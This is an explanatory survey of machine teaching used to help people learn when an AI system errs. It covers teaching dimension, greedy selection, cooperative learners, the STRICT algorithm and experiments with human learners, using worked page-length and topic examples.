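# Machine teaching applied to showing people how an AI system behaves

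## Teaching people about an AI system through chosen examples

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training examples so that a known learner acquires a target rule with as little teaching effort as possible. In most of the theory the learner is an algorithm, but it can also be a person, and the rule can be a fact about an AI system, such as that it fails on questions about music or on long documents. The teaching set then consists of cases the AI has already handled, each with the AI's answer and the correct answer. A computer chooses these cases and shows them to the person. If they are well chosen, the person can then predict how the AI will behave on new cases and decide when to rely on it.

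The choice of examples matters because people start relying on AI systems after seeing very few cases, and they generalize broadly from them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe how people often see a language model compose a poem or answer an intricate question and wrongly assume that it will not fail at anything basic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of generalization. Their respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. Across 18,972 such judgments, the revisions were regular enough for a program to predict them from the text of the questions, but they did not always match what the models could do.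 Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models, including GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would have picked for them.

A hypothetical case from the same paper shows how that can happen. Two models are perfect at arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model do calculus gives it all their math problems, so its average error in use is higher than that of the first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic.

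People's estimates of an AI system's accuracy improve with experience, but slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed for each task. People revised their beliefs about it in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, although the accuracies were unrelated. Someone who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of students doing data science with an AI assistant, some students needed more than five repeated failures to see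 that their picture of the assistant was wrong. The order of cases can also matter. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites evidence that good and bad first impressions affect later reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output.

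### A running example

Suppose an AI answers questions about documents of 1 to 100 pages. It is right on every document of up to 60 pages and wrong on every longer one. Real systems are less tidy, but this example is enough to define some terms.

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. For example, "the AI is right on documents of up to 60 pages and wrong on longer ones" is a classifier with two classes. Its decision boundary, the line between the classes, runs between 60 and 61 pages. The documents over 60 pages form an error region, a group of similar cases on which the AI is wrong unusually often. A person's mental model of the AI is what they believe about how it behaves, and their deferral rule tells them when to use the AI's answer and when to use their own. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) formally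 treats the mental model and the deferral rule as the same function, which takes a case, plus whatever the AI has told the person, and returns either "use the AI" or "answer yourself".

Someone who has seen this AI succeed on documents of 5 and 12 pages still can't tell where it starts to fail, because the limit could be anywhere from 12 to 100 pages.

### Choosing the examples as an optimisation problem

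The computer scientist Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, put the general problem in one line:

> minimise over D: loss(D) + effort(D)

D is the teaching set. Effort is what it takes to make the examples, deliver them and have the learner absorb them; the simplest version assigns the same effort to every example. Loss is the distance between the target rule and what the learner believes after studying D. Loss is hard to compute because the teacher has to know in advance what the learner would believe after studying any possible D. Nobody can look this up for a person, so it has to come from a learner model, which is a mathematical description of how the person turns examples into beliefs and answers. Zhu calls the teacher in this framework "almost omnipotent". It knows the target rule, every hypothesis (every rule the learner might believe)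 and how the learner reacts to any data. Its only restriction is that it may not give the learner the rule directly.

Zhu's learners are Bayesian. The simplest starts by treating every boundary as equally likely and discards any that an example contradicts. In the page-length problem, two examples are enough to teach this learner the boundary, a success at 60 pages and a failure at 61, because only the true boundary is consistent with both.

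Zhu then gives the learner poor eyesight, so to speak. Similar items are now hard to tell apart, and the effort becomes a constant c divided by the gap between the two examples. The loss is the logarithm of that gap, since a wider gap leaves more boundaries in play. Suppose c is ten pages:

| Teaching set | Loss | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| right at 60, wrong at 61 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| right at 55, wrong at 65 | 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
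| right at 40, wrong at 80 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 3.9 |

The best gap equals c. The pair that was perfect for the first learner is therefore the worst of the three for the second, even though the AI and the target rule are the same. In another of Zhu's examples, the effort outweighs the benefit, so the optimal teaching set is empty.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) restates the problem in a form that covers most later work. The teacher minimises a teaching risk plus a weighted teaching cost, subject to the condition that the learner's final rule is the one its learning algorithm produces from the teaching set D. This nests one optimisation inside another, because the learner fits a rule to the data while the teacher searches over all the data it could have shown. Even simple versions are NP-hard, so practical methods often give approximate answers. The overview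 also describes two constrained forms. The first finds the set with the lowest teaching cost that keeps the risk below a limit. The teaching dimension, which is the smallest number of examples that identifies a rule, is a special case of this form. The second limits the teaching cost and finds the lowest risk within that limit. It suits training staff on a new AI tool, where a hospital or law firm has perhaps twenty minutes of each person's time.

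*Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) presents machine teaching as an inverse problem to machine learning. Machine learning produces a rule from data, so machine teaching starts with the rule and looks for data that would produce it. Usually many sets would work, and the teacher chooses the smallest or the one that requires the least effort.

A teacher who already knows a rule may still need examples to teach it. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot convey the boundary to a student directly, and so has to pick good specimens. This reason for using examples is weaker for the page-length AI, whose developer could print "fails above 60 pages" on the first screen, and probably should. But the overview also allows for a teacher who knows everything about how a model behaves and has no compact way to state it, which will often be true of an AI's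 error regions. Statements can also lose their influence. Mozannar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a stated accuracy figure affected people's trust, but the effect quickly diminished once they watched the model at work.

*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* raises the more serious objection that lessons about what one specific AI knows go out of date as models change, so people would do better to learn how to adjust their expectations in general. An algorithm that can compute a new teaching set for each release partly answers this objection, provided someone reruns it and users return to study the new set.

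### Random examples, active learning and the other "machine teaching"

Zhu and colleagues compare how many examples a learner needs to locate a boundary on a line from 0 to 1 to within 0.001. With random examples, the learner needs on the order of 1,000. In active learning, the learner picks the questions and needs about 10, because each one halves the remaining interval. When a teacher who knows the boundary picks the examples, the learner needs two.

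The page-length example gives the same ordering. If documents arrive at random, with every length equally likely, the learner can be certain of the boundary only after seeing both a 60-page and a 61-page document, which takes 150 documents on average. A learner who chooses which documents to test the AI on, halving the remaining range each time, needs at most seven. The teacher again needs two. These savings apply to a learner who draws every valid conclusion from every example and never forgets one.

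For a user, active learning means trying the AI out. This is often sensible, but seven questions are enough only for someone who already suspects that length is what matters and can check the answers. The two approaches can also be combined. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), which reviews systems where people correct a program's outlines of objects in images, describes sessions in which the system proposes which view to look at and the human teacher decides where to mark it.

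The term "machine teaching" has a second meaning, in which a person teaches a machine. *Machine Teaching*, by Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft (2017), defines this research field as "making the teacher more productive at building machine learning models". Its concerns are those of software engineering: keeping versions of data, breaking a concept into parts, and debugging. *Interactive machine teaching*, by Ramos, Meek and colleagues, belongs to the same tradition. The equations in the 2018 overview apply whether the teacher is a person or a machine. In what follows, the machine teaches and the person learns.

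### Three different things to teach

"How the AI behaves" is still too vague to serve as a teaching target. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies that tested whether explanations help people understand a model. Every quantitative measure in those studies concerned the correct answer, the model's answer, or the cases where the two differ. Deciding when to defer to the AI also depends on the person's own mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues define the best deferral decision for each case by comparing the person's expected loss with the AI's. A teacher might therefore aim to teach the task itself, what the AI will answer, or when the AI is better than this particular person.

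These can call for different teaching sets. In a slightly less tidy version of the running example, the documents are leases, and the question for each is whether the tenant may leave early. The AI is right on 90% of leases up to 60 pages long. For longer leases it always answers "no", and because 60% of them allow the tenant to leave early, it is right on only 40%. A reader working alone with limited time is right on 95% of leases up to 30 pages and on 70% of longer ones.

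| What the person should learn | A small teaching set |
|---|---|
| The task | two short leases, alike except that one has an early-exit clause |
| What the AI will answer | two leases that both have the clause, of 60 and 61 pages |
| When the AI is better than they are | leases on either side of 30 pages and on either side of 60, each with a note of who does better at that length |

Length is irrelevant to the first set. In the second, both leases must contain the clause, because the AI would correctly answer "no" for a 61-page lease without it, and the learner would not notice a problem. The third set needs two boundaries, because the AI is more accurate than this reader only on leases of 31 to 60 pages. A colleague who is right 95% of the time at every length should never defer to the AI, and so needs a different lesson about it.

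Chen and colleagues point out that on a yes/no question, once a person can see the AI's answer, knowing that it is wrong is the same as knowing the right answer. On an open question, a person can know that the AI is wrong and still not know the right answer. Stringham and colleagues note that a person may correctly judge that they should avoid the AI on some problem but be unable to solve it themselves, so their final answers become no more accurate. An experimenter who looks only at those answers would conclude that the teaching had failed.

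### From the model learner to the person

The argument for using machine teaching on people is that the teaching set is optimal for the learner model and the learner model describes people, so the set is good for people. Zhu hoped for "optimal, personalized lessons for real, human students", as a UW–Madison news story quotes it, but acknowledged that working out the best lesson this way requires assuming a model of how the student learns.

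The first premise is mathematical and, apart from the approximations, sound. The argument depends mainly on the second. Zhu wrote in slides for a 2015 talk that a "good enough" model of the student is fine. The psychologist Timothy Rogers, one of Zhu's collaborators, says in UW–Madison's *Machine teaching research unites computer sciences, psychology* that the approach needs a good model of how the learner behaves. A small calculation in the 2018 overview suggests caution about what counts as good enough. The learner fits a straight line through the origin but pulls the slope towards zero with a certain strength. The teacher wants it to learn a slope of 1, assumes a strength of 1, and finds a single example that teaches exactly that slope. If the true strength is 2, the same example teaches a slope of two thirds. The teacher assumed the right kind of learner but got one number wrong, and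 it can't discover the error without testing the learner afterwards.

People differ from the models in larger ways than that, and they also differ from one another. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes) shows that no finite teaching set can give two such line-fitting learners exactly the same slope if their strengths differ, though the paper does not assume that real students are this simple. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) observes that most models of machine teaching assume a learner who makes no deductive errors, whereas humans and language models do make them when learning from a few examples. Biswas and colleagues also found that people update their beliefs less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Two examples are enough for Zhu's Bayesian learner, but they may only partly convince a person who updates half as much as the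 rule prescribes. That last inference is a guess, because the participants in the Biswas study were judging overall accuracy, not looking for a boundary.

*Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* found that people learned best from a teacher whose learner model had a limited memory, as people do, and concluded that such a teacher's advice works to the extent that its model fits real learners. A set of examples built on a rough model can therefore fall well short of the best possible set for a person and still beat examples picked at random. A trial with people can test only whether the set beats random examples, because nobody knows how to compute the best set for a real person.

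## Teaching dimension: the fewest examples that identify a rule

Two examples are enough to teach the page-length boundary, but only if the learner starts with a list of hypotheses, crosses off every one that an example contradicts, and always believes one of those that remain. Computer scientists call this a consistent learner, and they call the remaining hypotheses its version space. Two consistent learners with the same list may believe different hypotheses, because the definition doesn't specify which of the remaining ones a learner picks. A teacher who has to succeed with all such learners must therefore choose examples that rule out every hypothesis except the target rule.

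Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this requirement into a measure. A teaching set identifies a rule if no other rule in the class is consistent with all of its examples. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number of examples it takes to identify the hardest rule in it:

> TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set that identifies c)

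In *Teachability in Computational Learning*, Shinohara and Miyano (1990) had independently reached nearly the same idea. They called an identifying set a "key" and considered a class teachable if its keys stay reasonably small as the cases become more complex.

### Two classes of 101 rules

The AI in the running example is right on documents of up to 60 pages. The learner knows only that the limit is somewhere from 0 pages (the AI always fails) to 100, so there are 101 hypotheses. A success at 60 pages removes the 60 limits from 0 to 59. A failure at 61 pages removes the 40 limits from 61 to 100, leaving only the true one. If the AI could handle every document, a single success at 100 pages would be enough. Most limits take two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2.

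Now suppose that an AI answers questions on 100 topics and fails on either one topic or none. The learner again has 101 hypotheses. One failure on a music question leaves only one. But to teach that the AI has no weak topic, the teacher must show a success on every topic, because each success rules out only the hypothesis that the AI fails on that topic. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, the highest possible for a class of 101 rules.

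The table gives the number of examples a consistent learner needs to be certain of the rule. The figures for random cases are averages that assume every length or topic is equally likely.

| What is true of the AI | Teacher chooses | Learner asks | Random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right up to 60 pages | 2 | at most 7 | 150 |
| fails only on music | 1 | at most 100 | 100 |
| fails on no topic | 100 | 100 | 519 |

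A question about length can halve the list of hypotheses, whereas a question about one topic usually removes only one. Goldman and Kearns point out that, in the worst case, a learner must ask at least as many questions as the teaching dimension, because the questions and their answers form a teaching set.

Random documents do badly mainly because the learner has to be certain of the exact limit. After only 20 of them, about ten neighbouring limits are still possible on average, which is close enough for many purposes.

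### Successes, failures and scattered errors

In the topic example, one failure is enough to identify the rule because the learner already believes that the AI has at most one weak topic. Suppose the learner instead believes there could be up to two. If the AI fails on music and law, two failures identify the rule. If it fails only on music, the teacher has to show that failure and a success on each of the other 99 topics to rule out a second weakness.

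If any combination of the 100 topics can be weak, there are 2^100 hypotheses, and teaching any one of them takes 100 examples, one for each topic. The learner needs all of them because the AI's record on one topic, such as music, gives no information about its record on another, such as law.

Errors that follow a pattern are much easier to teach. Suppose documents have six yes/no properties, which makes 64 kinds of document, and the AI fails exactly when a document is scanned, is in French and contains a table. If the learner knows that failures depend on some combination of properties, Goldman and Kearns's method takes five examples. The teacher shows two failures that share these three properties and differ in the other three, and three successes that each lack a different one of the shared properties.

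A sentence of background information can also reduce the number of examples needed. Goldman and Kearns proved that whenever a class has the highest possible teaching dimension, removing one particular rule lowers it to 1. In the topic example, that rule is "no weak topic". If a developer can truthfully tell users that the AI has exactly one weak topic, users need only 1 example instead of 100.

The figure of 100 also reflects a very strict standard. If a user wrongly believes that a faultless AI fails on chess, the teaching counts as a failure, even though the user is right about the other 99 topics. Goldman and Kearns suggested studying a variant in which the teacher has to eliminate only rules that are badly wrong. If one mistaken topic in 100 is acceptable, teaching "no weak topic" takes no examples.

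A consistent learner can rule out the correct hypothesis when the AI's behaviour is less regular than the hypotheses allow. The lease-reading AI is right on 90% of leases up to 60 pages long. If the teacher shows one of its failures on a 20-page lease, a consistent learner rules out every limit from 20 pages up, including the true limit of 60. The teacher can avoid this by leaving out such exceptions, but the learner then believes that the AI never fails on a short lease.

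A learner's own mistakes can do similar damage. Telle and colleagues note that a learner who wrongly judges the target rule to be inconsistent with an example will rule it out permanently. They tested the effect of such mistakes by asking a small language model, GPT-5-nano, which of the primes 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number. Only one of these primes divided each number, so any number was enough, in principle, to identify the prime. The model named the wrong prime less than 10% of the time when given numbers whose divisibility it rarely misjudged. With numbers it often misjudged, its error rate could exceed 50% and sometimes reached 100%. They propose that teachers aim for a high probability that the learner reaches an approximately correct rule, which takes more examples the more error-prone the learner is. People also depart from the consistent learner in the opposite way, by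 holding on to rules that an example has contradicted.

### Finding the smallest set

Each example rules out some wrong hypotheses, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is the set-cover problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every item. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) proved that finding the smallest teaching set is also NP-hard for a natural class of rules, those that combine two straight boundaries, such as "the AI is right when two weighted scores are both high enough".

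The usual workaround is greedy selection. The teacher first picks the example that removes the most wrong hypotheses, then the one that removes the most of those left, and so on until none remain. In the page-length problem this gives the best set, since the success at 60 pages removes 60 limits and the failure at 61 removes the other 40. But greedy selection can also choose more examples than necessary. Suppose there are six wrong hypotheses. Example A removes numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, example B removes 1, 2 and 3, and example C removes 4, 5 and 6. Greedy selection starts with A and then has to add both B and C, although B and C alone would have been enough.

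A greedy set can be only so much larger than the smallest set. If some set of m examples removes all the wrong hypotheses, then at every step at least one of those m removes 1/m or more of the wrong hypotheses still left, and the greedy choice removes at least as many. Shinohara and Miyano give a general guarantee that, for a class of N rules, the greedy set is at most ln N + 1 times the size of the smallest. For 101 rules, that factor is 5.6. If the smallest set for one of those 101 rules has two examples, greedy selection removes at least half of the remaining wrong hypotheses each time and finishes within seven examples.

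An example never rules out more wrong hypotheses late in a lesson than it would have at the start. Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing returns submodularity, and it makes greedy selection a reasonable method for many other measures of teaching success. With real users, listing the hypotheses is usually harder than choosing the examples.

### Learners who know that a teacher chose the examples

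Few people would insist on 100 successes before believing that an AI has no weak topic. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) uses a class with the same structure to explain why they might not need that many. A learner who assumes that the teacher is helpful can reason that the teacher would have shown a failure if there were one, so a single success is enough.

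Their recursive teaching dimension builds this kind of reasoning into the measure. The procedure removes the rules with the smallest teaching sets, then repeats with the remaining rules, which now have fewer rivals. In the topic example, the first stage removes the 100 rules that name a weak topic, each of which needs one example. "No weak topic" is then the only rule left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set at any stage, which here is 1 instead of 100.

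The preference-based teaching dimension, which Zhu and colleagues describe alongside it, assumes that the teacher and learner rank the hypotheses in the same order. The learner believes the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits the examples, so the teacher has to rule out only those ranked above the target. If users start out assuming that an AI has no weak topic, they need no examples when that is true, and one example to identify the weak topic when there is one.

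These savings are safe only if the teacher chooses examples for the learner's benefit. A sales demonstration consists of successes whether or not the AI has a weak topic, so someone who treats it as a helpful lesson will conclude that the AI has none.

Letting learners reason about the teacher's choices also lets the two agree on a code. They could decide that showing a document of k pages means "the limit is k", whatever the AI did with the document. One example would then identify any limit from 1 to 100. Theorists call this collusion and exclude it because it would make nearly every class of rules look trivially easy to teach, and because a real user does not know the code.

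Goldman and Kearns ruled out collusion by requiring the examples to work for every consistent learner, which is also why "no weak topic" took so many examples to teach. Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, instead let the teacher choose examples for a particular learner but still forbade codes. Under their condition, as Zilles and colleagues state it, the learner must reach the same conclusion if someone adds more true examples to the teacher's set. The page code fails this test because a second document would make the message ambiguous. The trusting learner passes because further successes would not change its conclusion, whether that is "no weak topic" or, after a failure on music, "fails on music".

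Theorists have not settled on one definition of collusion. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, report that some researchers have recently found the condition unnatural in certain applications and proposed others. They also describe the large open question of whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most a fixed multiple of the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way, and it governs how many random examples learning takes. The best upper bound so far on the recursive teaching dimension grows with the square of the VC dimension.

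### How people choose examples when they teach

Under the theory, a teacher should start at the boundary, but people do not seem to teach that way. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot whether a person can pick up an object with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and marked each object as graspable or not. They then held up photographs one at a time and told the robot whether each object was graspable, using as few photographs as they felt necessary. The robot followed their movements with its gaze but, unknown to the participants, learned nothing.

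The average lesson had about eight examples, and nobody began at or near the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Fourteen of the 31 people alternated between the two ends of the ruler and worked inwards, and another fourteen moved along it in one direction. The other three used only graspable objects, and all three had been allowed to explain their choices in ordinary language. In interviews, most participants said they had wanted to start with clear examples.

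Khan and colleagues suggest that teachers who began with extreme examples and worked towards the boundary were allowing for irrelevant features. Their model learner considers rules that each depend on a single feature, such as a document's length, age or number of tables. It picks at random a rule that fits the examples so far and keeps it until an example contradicts it. Two documents of 60 and 61 pages hardly differ in length but probably differ in age and number of tables, so nearly all the rules that fit them concern features other than length. Documents of 5 and 95 pages locate the boundary less precisely, but a much larger share of the rules that fit them concern length.

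To find the best pair, put the relevant feature on a scale from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and let c be the total difference between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. The learner's expected error is lowest when the examples are at a and 1 − a, where

> a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

If c is 0, then a is 0.5, which gives the boundary pair. With nine irrelevant features, c averages 3 and the best pair is at 0.94 and 0.06. After seeing this pair, the learner is still wrong on about 44% of new cases, compared with 50% after the boundary pair. Further examples quickly eliminate the rules about irrelevant features, and the best positions for the next three positive examples are then roughly 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61.

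A teacher of AI behaviour could often use two examples that are alike in everything except length, such as one contract with and without an extra blank page. In the formula, c is then 0, so the boundary pair is best again. This works only when the teacher can make up examples, because a pool of real documents will rarely contain such a pair.

The explanation is plausible, but Khan and colleagues devised it after seeing the data, and it does not explain the other seventeen lessons. It predicts that people would start at the boundary if the objects had no irrelevant features, but the researchers had not yet tested this. The participants' own reason, that they wanted clear examples, would explain where they started just as well.

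In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. The robot learned by keeping the hypotheses most consistent with its examples. Three of the six features matter, so the five-example method for combinations applies. Only six people narrowed the robot's hypotheses to the correct rule, and they used almost eleven examples on average. Nearly everyone started with a house, and most of the houses they showed were informative, but only about a third of their counterexamples eliminated as many hypotheses as possible.

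In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz explained the optimal method to ten people, and only one taught a similar rule in five examples. The usual mistake was to vary the same property again instead of moving on to the next one. A computer would not make that mistake, which is one argument for letting it choose the examples.

In both studies, however, people taught a robot, so the results do not show what a person would learn from an optimal set. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Japanese listeners learned to distinguish the English sounds r and l better when they heard exaggerated versions first. Other experiments have found that examples right next to a boundary can impair human learning.

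## Learners who switch between rules

A consistent learner permanently rejects a rule as soon as one example contradicts it. People sometimes return to such a rule because they have forgotten the example, misread it or attributed it to chance. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) modelled this behaviour in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*. Their learner believes one rule at a time and keeps it until an example contradicts it. The learner then picks a rule at random, with better odds for rules that fewer examples have contradicted, and may pick the same rule again. It does not know that a teacher is choosing the examples, so it draws no conclusions from what the teacher leaves out.

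After t examples, a learner whose rule has just failed jumps to rule h with probability

> P_t(h) = P_0(h) × [product, over the examples that contradict h, of 1 / (1 + e^(αc))] / Z_t

P_0(h) is the probability that the learner starts with h, and Z_t rescales the results to add up to 1. The number c is the confidence of h's wrong answer. For a rule with a boundary, c grows with the distance between the example and that boundary.

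The parameter α sets how much a contradiction lowers a rule's weight. If α is close to 0, each contradiction roughly halves the weight. If α is 2 and c is 1, the weight drops to 12% of what it was. As α grows without limit, the fraction that remains shrinks to 0 and a single contradiction removes the rule, as it does for the consistent learner. No value of α leaves more than half the weight, so the model cannot describe someone who ignores a contradiction.

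Suppose a user of the document AI starts out considering three rules equally likely: it fails above 60 pages (the true rule), it fails on scans, or it fails on French documents. Each example that contradicts a rule multiplies that rule's weight by 0.2. The teacher first shows a success on a ten-page French scan, then a failure on an 80-page English document that is not a scan, and each example contradicts both wrong rules.

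| Examples shown | Weight of the true rule | Weight of each wrong rule | Chance of picking the true rule in a jump | Chance of believing the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The last two columns differ because a learner who already believes the true rule never switches away from it, although a lemma in the paper equates them. The formula's figure is never too high, and the stopping rule described below is conservative enough to allow for the difference.

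This learner also copes better with exceptions, such as the lease-reading AI's occasional failure on a short lease. An exception only lowers the true rule's weight, and later examples can restore it.

### The STRICT algorithm

Since this learner might believe a wrong rule after any number of examples, the teacher cannot aim for certainty. Singla and colleagues aim for a low expected error instead:

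> E[err | A] = sum over all rules h of P(h | A) × err(h)

P(h | A) is the probability of h after the learner sees the teaching set A, and err(h) is the share of the available examples on which h and the target rule disagree. The teacher's task is to find the smallest set that brings the expected error down to a chosen limit, ε. This task is NP-hard, as it is for the consistent learner.

The rescaling by Z makes the expected error awkward to work with. When an example lowers the weight of one wrong rule, rescaling raises the probability of all the rules it did not contradict, and some of those may be wrong too. The researchers' algorithm, STRICT, therefore uses a substitute that leaves the rescaling out:

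> F(A) = sum over all rules h of [P_0(h) − Q(h | A)] × err(h)

Q(h | A) is P_0(h) multiplied by the factors for the examples in A that contradict h. F measures how much error the examples have removed. It is submodular, meaning that an example adds no more to F when other examples have already been shown. In the case above, the first contradiction cuts Q for each wrong rule from 0.33 to 0.07, but the second only cuts it from 0.07 to 0.01. STRICT therefore greedily adds the example that raises F the most at each step. It stops when the remaining error, the sum of Q(h | A) × err(h), is no more than ε times the target rule's starting probability.

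Suppose each wrong rule makes a false prediction on 30% of documents and the limit ε is 10%. The expected error starts at 20%. By the formula, one example lowers it to 8.6%, which is already below the limit. But the remaining error is 0.04 and the stopping rule requires at most 0.033, so STRICT shows a second example, which lowers the expected error to 2.2%.

STRICT is guaranteed to stop with the expected error within the limit, after at most n × ln(1/(pε)) examples. Here p is the target rule's starting probability, and n is the size of the smallest set that would bring the expected error down to pε/2. In the example, n is 3 and the bound is 10, although STRICT needed only two examples. The bound gets looser the less likely people are to think of the true rule at the start, which is a concern if an AI fails for reasons that would not occur to its users. A second theorem, for rules with straight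 boundaries and a sufficiently varied pool of examples, limits the number of examples to 8 ln²(2/ε), or about 72 for an error of 10%.

In simulations, STRICT began with easy examples and moved on to harder ones, while a teacher built for the consistent learner began with hard ones. STRICT starts with easy examples because a contradiction counts for more when the wrong rule made a confident prediction. But if page length is the only feature the rules use, the boundary is still the best place to start, because a failure at 61 pages contradicts every limit that is too high, and does so more strongly than a failure on a longer document would. Easy examples come first only when some of the wrong rules depend on other features. Khan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the way people teach.

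### Three tasks on Mechanical Turk

Singla and colleagues tested STRICT on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers learned to recognise one of two invented insect species, to tell butterflies from moths, and to pick out an endangered woodpecker.

STRICT needs a list of rules that people might believe, and the researchers obtained it differently each time. They drew the insects themselves so that only head size and head colour mattered. The rules for the insects covered people who use a feature correctly, ignore it or use it backwards.

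For the butterflies and moths, 60 workers first labelled 160 photographs without any teaching. A program used these labels to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map and to estimate, for each worker, the straight line that best separated the photographs that worker called butterflies from the rest. The researchers used 15 of these lines and added the most accurate line they could fit, which served as the target rule.

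For the woodpecker task, the researchers started with 312 attributes, such as forehead colour, that workers had marked on each photograph. They kept the 13 that varied most between woodpecker species and listed every rule that used one or two of them. Adding a three-feature target rule brought the total to 339. Only the butterfly task took its rules from people's answers. In all three tasks, the researchers removed the few teaching images that the target rule misclassified.

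Each worker saw between zero and nine teaching images, guessed the answer for each and then saw the correct answer. Workers then took a test on 10 or 16 new images without feedback. Groups of 30 to 60 workers learned from images chosen by STRICT, by a teacher that assumed a consistent learner, or at random. The p-values below give the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good.

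| Task | Workers | Error rates across groups | STRICT against no teaching | STRICT against random images | STRICT against the consistent-learner teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 780 | 30–50% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | 15–35% | p = 0.01 | none given | none given |
| Woodpeckers | 520 | 20–50% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.07 | p = 0.002 |

Teaching clearly helped, and workers taught by STRICT made fewer errors the more images they saw. The evidence that STRICT's choice of images matters is weaker. STRICT did better than random images in all three tasks, but the tests compared group averages matched by lesson length, which gives only four pairs each for the insects and the woodpeckers.

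The consistent-learner teacher did worse than STRICT in every task. It started with hard images and soon calculated that the worker must have found the target rule. After that, it picked images at random because, according to its model, the worker had nothing left to learn.

The butterfly procedure would carry over to lessons about an AI. A developer could ask 60 people to predict whether the AI will be right on a set of cases, infer the rules behind their predictions, and use those rules to choose the teaching examples.

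### Adapting to each learner's answers

STRICT fixes the whole lesson in advance, which Singla and colleagues preferred because it is easier to deploy. Their earlier version, in *On Actively Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues), used each worker's answers to estimate which rule that worker currently believed, then showed the image on which the worker's expected answer differed most from the target rule's. In that model, a learner whose rule fails is more likely to switch to a similar rule than to a very different one.

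This preference for similar rules determines how much a teacher can gain by adapting. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) studied learners who always pick a rule that fits the examples. They proved that if a learner's next rule does not depend on the current one, watching the learner does not reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case. If learners prefer small changes and sometimes have several equally good options, watching them can greatly reduce that number, because the teacher can lead them to the target rule step by step.

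To test whether people prefer small changes, Chen and colleagues had 215 people draw one or two rectangles to enclose every green cell on a grid and no blue ones. The researchers then changed some of the coloured cells and asked participants to adjust their rectangles. People mostly moved the edges as little as possible. Of those who had needed two rectangles but now needed only one, 89% kept two. The interface may have encouraged this, since people could drag the edges of an existing rectangle instead of starting again.

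In a second study, 200 people each took five short lessons in which the program revealed one cell at a time. People needed the fewest examples with the adaptive teacher and the most with random choice. The greedy teacher for consistent learners did almost as well as the adaptive one when the target was two rectangles, but much worse when people started with two rectangles in mind and the target was one. By analogy, someone who believes an AI has two error regions when it has only one may need a lesson that first removes the extra region and then corrects the other.

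In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) built an adaptive teacher that needs no list of rules. It uses the learner's past answers on similar images to estimate how likely they are to label each image correctly. It then shows the image that should most reduce the predicted errors on the remaining images if the learner labels it correctly. Mechanical Turk workers used it to learn Chinese characters, butterfly species, seabed animals and leaves, with three to five classes in each set. They saw three teaching images per class and then ten test images per class. Between 25 and 35 people completed each combination of image set and teaching method.

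| How the program chose the teaching images | Average test score |
|---|---|
| By adapting to the learner's answers | 0.73 |
| At random | 0.67 |
| By showing the image the learner seemed most likely to get wrong | 0.66 |
| By the adaptive method, but fixed in advance as if every answer would be right | 0.64 |
| By repeating the most typical images of each class | 0.58 |

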